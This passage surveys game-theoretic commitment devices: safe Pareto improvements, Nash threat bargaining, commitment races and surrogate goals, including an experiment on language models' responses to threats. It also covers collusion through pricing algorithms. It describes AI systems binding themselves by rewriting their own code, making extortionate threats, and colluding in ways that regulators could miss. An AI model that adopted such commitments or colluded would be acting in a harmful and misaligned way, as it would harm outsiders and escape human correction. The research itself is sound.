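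Gradual commitment also leaves several outcomes possible in games that are more like the dilemma. In one three-action example of Dutta and Ishii, the only equilibrium without commitments gives each player 1, while cooperation would give each 3. The players can reach cooperation if Row first gives up the action that exploits a cooperator, which is safe for Row, and Column can then safely do the same. If Column went first, Row would take advantage of the concession and get 7. The outcome with 1 each also remains possible. In another example, the only equilibrium without commitments is efficient and gives each player 8. With commitments, both players may rule out the actions that lead to it and end up with 6 each.

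Some experimental evidence supports the method when the players' interests coincide. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos studied the minimum-effort game, where groups often fail to coordinate. Participants who could gradually commit to what they had announced earned more than those who could only communicate without committing.

### Negotiation rules that remove inefficient outcomes

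Kalai and colleagues suggest it may be desirable to design a set of devices that produces only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) study a mediator who does not know the payoffs and can only set the order in which players make public, unconditional commitments. With two players, a suitable order makes an efficient outcome possible whatever the payoffs are. They prove an impossibility result for four or more players.

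Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, proposes a negotiation that works for any number of players:

1. The players take turns announcing exactly how they will play.
2. They take turns accepting or rejecting the resulting plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the plan binds them. If anyone rejects it, they start another round.
4. If the last round fails, they play the game without commitments.

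Any player can reject a plan and get the outcome the next round would produce, so an extra round never makes anyone worse off. If that outcome would be inefficient, some plan is better for everyone, and Xiong shows that the extra round then makes every player strictly better off. Payoffs cannot rise indefinitely in a game with finitely many outcomes, so with enough rounds every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient.

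The proof assumes that players of the original game move in turn and see every move, and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. It also assumes an enforcer who can punish a broken commitment with something worse than any outcome of the game.

The one-shot dilemma does not meet the first condition because its players move simultaneously. For such games, Xiong gets the same guarantee only by also punishing players who fail to agree, which makes the negotiation much less voluntary. In matching pennies, for example, the player who has to announce first would be certain to lose and get −1, rather than the average of 0 from choosing at random. Without that punishment, Xiong shows only that at least one equilibrium is efficient, using a final vote in which a plan passes unless everyone rejects it.

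Efficiency also does not determine who benefits. Suppose the players of the insist-or-yield game move in turn, with Row first. Row insists, Column yields, and Row gets 3 while Column gets 2. This outcome is efficient, so Column cannot get more unless Row accepts less. The negotiation therefore does not remove Row's advantage from moving first, which the next section examines.

### Safe Pareto improvements

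The proposals so far try to get the players to agree on an outcome. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether principals can instead make disagreement less harmful. In their baseline, each principal simply tells her agent to play the game well. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the baseline instructions would.

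In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. Call the countries Row and Column. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Column's commission demands | Column's commission refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's commission demands** | −5, −5 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Row's commission refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the countries tell their commissions to write "demand" or "refrain" on a slip of paper. If both write "demand", the countries divide the desert and get 1 each, but the commissions receive the same penalty as if there had been a war. Otherwise, the countries do what their commissions wrote.

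The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5, and in every other case the result is unchanged. The countries can therefore see that the change is safe without estimating how likely war was. For instance, if the commissions play the equilibrium in which each demands one time in six, war would have occurred one time in 36, and each country's average rises from 5/6 to 1.

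The penalty is essential. If the commissions benefited from avoiding war as their countries do, each would do better by demanding, no matter what the other did. Both would then always demand, and each country would get 1. In cases where Column's commission would otherwise have given way, Row would get 1 instead of 2.

Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's. Otherwise, Column could give peaceful instructions and Row could still send an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same kind of self-reference as CliqueBot. Each program follows the new instructions if the other program is identical, and otherwise makes a military demand. They prove that any safe Pareto improvement can occur in a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least the individually rational payoff. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that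 players can verify afterwards.

The argument assumes that the agents never choose a strictly dominated action, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. It also assumes that the agents have no interests of their own. A commission that dreaded war, for example, might become bolder once a clash meant only a penalty, and the change would no longer be safe.

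Sometimes only one principal has to give new instructions. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource. Row's robot would steal from the resource, so Column's robot guards it, which makes both robots less productive. If Row commits her robot not to steal, Column's robot can stop guarding. Row also has to adjust her robot's incentives so that it faces the same choice between projects as before. Otherwise, Column might worry that the change would make Row's favourite project more likely.

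The method can also make conflicts between plans less harmful in the dilemma. Suppose the agents choose which plan to name and earn what their principals would have received if conflicting plans led to mutual defection, but the principals actually cooperate whenever the plans conflict. If the agents choose at random as in the equilibrium above, each principal's average payoff rises from 1.43 to 2.94.

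Some comparisons between games have no safe answer. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two people should play chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play chicken.

### Disagreement about the improvement

The countries may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If both commissions demand the desert, each country would like to be the one that gets it. Either result, or an equal division, is better for both than war. But if their instructions name different replacements for war and require an exact match, the countries have the same problem as players who name different plans. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that choosing between safe Pareto improvements is a problem in its own right.

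In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build improvements from programs that start with the outcome their default versions would produce and, if it is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both players. They call this renegotiation, although it takes place between the two programs rather than between a principal and an agent.

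This construction suggests a partial reply. Suppose each country's program lists the replacements for war that it would accept, and the programs adopt the best one on both lists. If Row lists only "Row gets the desert" and Column lists only "Column gets the desert", the lists share no outcome and the countries go to war. But each country could add "nobody gets the desert", which gives both of them 0. Every efficient outcome gives each country at least 0, so this addition would never displace an efficient outcome on both lists. It would only replace war, saving each country 5 of the 6 units that an equal division would save.

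The reply assumes that neither country becomes greedier once a clash is less dangerous. A country that would have listed an equal division to avoid war might hold out for the whole desert if all it risked was getting 0. Keeping the commissions' incentives fixed does not prevent this, because the countries themselves write the lists.

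## Can the same commitments be used to threaten or to collude?

Players can also use contracts that punish defection to extract payments. In the dilemma, Row can publish a contract under which her side cooperates if Column commits to cooperate, and defects otherwise. She could also require Column to hand over slightly less than 2 units. Column would then get just over 1 by complying and 1 by refusing, so Column pays. The punishment in both contracts is that Row's side defects, and a court or machine that can enforce the first contract can enforce the second.

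Row cannot demand more than 2, because Column loses only the gain from cooperation by refusing. Row could demand more with a more damaging punishment.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the players choose their threats. The model has two stages:

1. Each player chooses a threat and must carry it out if the talks fail.
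2. Knowing both threats, the players bargain. They settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that player would get if both carried out their threats.

If the players can pay each other money, then in the second stage they choose the actions with the largest total payoff and split the gain equally. In the dilemma, each player's best threat is to defect, which would leave them with 1 each. Mutual cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6, so each gains 2 and ends up with 3.

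Now give Row a third action, sabotage.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row sabotages** | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |

In ordinary play the new action makes no difference, because Row always gets more by defecting. But threatening to use it changes how the players divide the total. If the talks fail, Row gets 0 and Column gets −4. An agreement raises the total from −4 to 6, and the players split the gain of 10 equally. Both cooperate without any sabotage, and Column pays Row 2, which leaves Row with 5 and Column with 1.

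*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a formula for this division. Each player starts with 3, which is half of the largest total. Row then gains, and Column loses, the value of a second game, in which Row tries to maximise half the difference between her payoff and Column's, and Column tries to minimise it. Row can secure 2 by sabotaging, and Column can hold her to 2 by defecting, so Row's share is 3 + 2 = 5 and Column's is 3 − 2 = 1.

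The best threat is not always destructive. Without an agreement, the two hot-dog vendors in Kalai and Kalai's example would both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat. By selling in different places, they can raise the total from $400 to $680, and each gets half of the extra $280.

One of the axioms behind the formula is that an additional action never lowers its owner's payoff. Kalai and Kalai defend this by arguing that an arbitrator should not penalise players for revealing more options. But it also means that a player never loses by gaining a more harmful threat. If sabotage left Column with −8 instead of −4, the division would be 7 for Row and −1 for Column, and Column would be better off without binding commitments, when both players would defect. An objection raised in the discussion of Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions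 (2/2)* (2022) is that such a solution encourages players to invent ever nastier threats. If Column could threaten equally harmful sabotage, the division would return to 3 each, but a breakdown in the talks could then hurt both players far more.

The folk theorems in the earlier sections give Column little protection because they guarantee each player only their individually rational payoff. Row's ability to sabotage lowers Column's from 1 to −4.

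Once talks have failed, Row would get more by defecting than by carrying out her threat, so the threat works only if something would make her carry it out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that this is much less of a problem in repeated games. In a one-shot game, Row can make her threat credible with a delegation contract that pays her agent to sabotage Column unless Column pays.

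Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between variable threats, where players can commit to retaliation of their choice, and fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement. Public contracts can turn fixed threats into variable ones, and in this example that alone cuts Column's payoff from 3 to 1. Row may not have to mention sabotage, because players also make side payments in response to implicit threats (Kohlberg and Neyman 2021).

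### The race to commit first

In Nash's model, the players choose their threats without seeing each other's and then have to agree on terms. If Row can publish a binding demand before Column commits to anything, there is nothing left to negotiate. Column would pay almost 7 to avoid the sabotage, leaving Row with almost 10. Committing first is worth more to Row than the ability to sabotage is under Nash's rules.

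A game of chicken shows the effect of timing without any special weapon. Each player takes a soft or a hard position.

| | Column is soft | Column is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is soft** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row is hard** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row visibly commits to the hard position first, Column's best reply is to be soft, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 1. Each player would give up almost 4 to commit first instead of second.

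If both players commit without seeing each other's choice, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each is hard with probability *p*. A hard player expects 5(1 − *p*) and a soft one expects 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. The worst outcome for both, in which both are hard, then occurs 4/9 of the time, and each player averages 5/3. Each would have had 3 if neither could commit and both had stayed soft.

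The danger of a collision may not stop players from hurrying to commit first. Suppose that when both hurry, their commitments collide with probability *c*, and otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Against someone who hurries, hurrying brings an average of 3(1 − *c*) and waiting brings 1. Against someone who waits, hurrying brings 5 and waiting brings 3, because both players stay soft. Hurrying is therefore better in both cases as long as *c* is below 2/3. If half of all races end in a collision, both players still hurry and average 1.5 each. They would each get 3 if both waited, so the ability to commit, which solved the original prisoner's dilemma, has created a new one.

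Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the race to commit first as a danger for any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, and they gain by making commitments that others will learn about. An agent commits first if it commits before learning what the other has done, even if it does so later in time. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would all benefit if they all thought for longer before committing, but each benefits from committing while it still knows little.

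Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse for advanced AI systems than for people. An AI system might bind itself by altering its own code, and might convince others of this more easily than a person could. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. He is not certain that the problem is big. His argument depends on commitments being quick to make and hard to undo, and the earlier sections showed how much that requires today.

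### Refusing to give in

If Column publicly commits to ignoring the threat of sabotage before Row signs her contract, Row has no reason to make the threat. The contract would bring her 0, while mutual defection would bring her 1.

This defence also depends on timing. If Row has already committed, refusing leaves Column with −4, which is 5 less than the 1 Column would get by giving in. Row might also not notice the refusal or not believe it. If Row carries out the sabotage with probability *e* and otherwise agrees to equal terms, Column averages 3 − 7*e*, which is better than giving in only if *e* is less than 2/7, or about 29%.

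Column also needs a definition of a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a harmful action that the other side would otherwise have no interest in taking. This definition works well in the dilemma. Row would defect anyway if she expected no cooperation, so her refusal to cooperate with a defector is not a threat, while sabotage clearly is. But in other games, cooperation depends on punishments that no player would otherwise want to carry out. For example, the duopolists in an earlier section could support an unequal split by promising to flood the market after a deviation. A firm that ignored all such promises would also give up some of the cooperation they make possible.

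Two players may also disagree about which demands count as bullying. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they are locked into a war that neither wanted.

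### Commitments with a way out

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example of a collision. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. They could avoid the collision by adding a clause that withdraws the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one.

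But an opponent who reads the clause knows that a firm demand will succeed. In the game of chicken, two players with withdrawable hard commitments both back down and get 3. If only one commitment is withdrawable, its owner gets 1 and the other player gets 5. If neither is, both get 0. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the players face the same problem when deciding whether to include the clause.

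A rule that is soft towards an identical rule and hard towards everything else does better in theory. If both players adopt it, each gets 3. A player who switches to an unconditional hard commitment gets 0, and one who switches to soft gets 1. This is the copy-matching contract from the earlier sections, and it is brittle here too. If Column has already locked in a hard position, or has written a slightly different rule, Row's rule causes the collision it was meant to prevent.

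### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra aim that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten that aim instead of something the principal cares about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill them.

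In the sabotage game, carrying out the threat leaves Row 1 unit worse off than mutual defection would. Suppose Column's agent treats the prospect of Row burning 1 unit of her own money as if it were sabotage. Row can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will still pay her 2. If the talks fail and Row has to carry out the threat, she gets 0 as before, but Column gets 1 instead of −4. If this happens one time in ten, Column's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.

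The surrogate goal does not stop the extortion. Column still pays, so Row has no reason to resist the surrogate goal. Baumann warns that if a measure makes threats less profitable, extortionists may punish the agent by targeting its original goal, to discourage such measures. Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, like the slips of paper in the previous section, and they too work only if the agent takes the harmless threat as seriously as the real one.

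Oesterheld and colleagues tested methods for getting language models to respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat (such as spending $100 on advertisements against the user's business) and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same (such as burning $100). A method succeeds if the model gives in to both equally often.

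Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning or a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates the message into the ordinary threat in a fresh copy of the conversation, then responds to the translation in another copy. When it responds, the model therefore has no information that the original threat was harmless, so it cannot discount the threat. This method also interfered least with the model's behaviour in other situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for current models.

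The experiment did not test whether the threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. Column would have to show Row that it has this goal, as with any other objective. Baumann points out that once the agent cares about the surrogate goal, it would rather keep the goal secret, because revealing it invites threats. He suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start.

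Row could also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. If the agent cares about them equally, Row has no particular reason to threaten the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, though this could backfire if Row never hears of the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as another obstacle, because each side may not know how attractive the two threats are to the other.

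As with other safe Pareto improvements, a player may demand more once a clash is less dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a counterparty who foresees this may not want to take part. It could help if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, because it then still has something to lose from a threat. Whoever sets the demands before the goal is adopted may have nothing at stake. But a developer's sensible-looking safety rule, such as forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, could accidentally prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one.

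### When cooperation harms outsiders

An outcome can be Pareto-efficient for the players and still be bad for everyone else, because the definition covers only the players. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, and the public may well prefer that they confess.

The same is true of firms. *On the Nash Solution* discusses Nash's theory as a general solution for duopoly, on the grounds that each seller can earn more if the other cooperates, but the buyers have no say in that bargain.

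**Price-matching promises** look like competition. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing to supply. At price *p*, buyers want 10 − *p* units in total. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same. Without promises, each shop undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. A monopolist would charge 5 and earn 25.

Now both shops promise to match any lower posted price. If each posts 5, each earns 12.5. Without the promises, a shop that cut its price to 4 would have taken all the customers and earned 24, but now the other shop also charges 4 and each earns only 12. Posting more than 5 does not help. If the other shop posts less than 5, a shop that posts 5 will match that price. Posting 5, the monopoly price, is therefore never worse than posting any other price. Kalai and colleagues credit this result to papers by Salop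 and by Kalai and Satterthwaite, both from 1986.

The shops gain 25 in total. The buyers' surplus (the most they would have paid minus what they do pay) falls from 50 to 12.5, so they lose 37.5. If the buyers were players too, the monopoly price would not be efficient, because they could pay the shops 30 to charge nothing and everyone would be better off. Thousands of separate buyers can rarely organise such a deal.

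**Managers' pay** can have the same effect. The table adds the buyers to the duopoly from the earlier sections.

| | Price | Owners' total profit | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay based on profit and sales | 16 | 144 | 288 | 432 |
| No delegation | 20 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Pay that supports the joint maximum | 25 | 225 | 112.5 | 337.5 |

The contracts in the first row leave both owners worse off, but they are the best of the three for buyers and give the highest total. Compared with no delegation, the owners gain 25 under the cooperative contracts and the buyers lose 87.5.

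The relative-performance contract that supports the joint maximum penalises a manager for his rival's profit, so it looks competitive. An authority that searches for collusion by looking for managers who earn more when a competitor does well could miss it. Merzoni notes that his version works without an open commitment to cooperate. He adds that managers of rival firms often belong to the same social group, which helps them observe one another's circumstances.

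Pricing algorithms can carry out a similar response without anyone reading a newspaper advertisement. Suppose customers arrive evenly through the day, and one of the shops cuts its price to just under 5. That shop takes the whole market, worth almost 25 a day, until its rival's program reacts. If the program only matches the new price, the cut is profitable, because the first shop doubles its sales for a while and loses almost nothing afterwards. If the program instead charges nothing for the rest of the day, the first shop earns less than its usual 12.5 whenever the program reacts within twelve hours. A program will give the goods away as instructed if its owner cannot intervene, whereas a human manager might hesitate.

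Programs that read each other's code could respond to a price cut before anyone had bought anything at the lower price. In 2015, Salcedo studied a related model in which firms can sometimes work out each other's algorithms and then revise their own. He found that, under certain conditions, every equilibrium brings joint profits close to a monopolist's. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues simulated also became cooperative once they were transparent enough to one another. Between sellers, that cooperation would mean high prices.

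Neither firm has to message the other or sign anything with it, which makes an agreement hard to prove. But if the code is public, a competition authority could run the two programs, feed one a price cut and see how the other responds. If the firms showed each other only a cryptographic proof of how their programs behave, the authority would have to demand the code.
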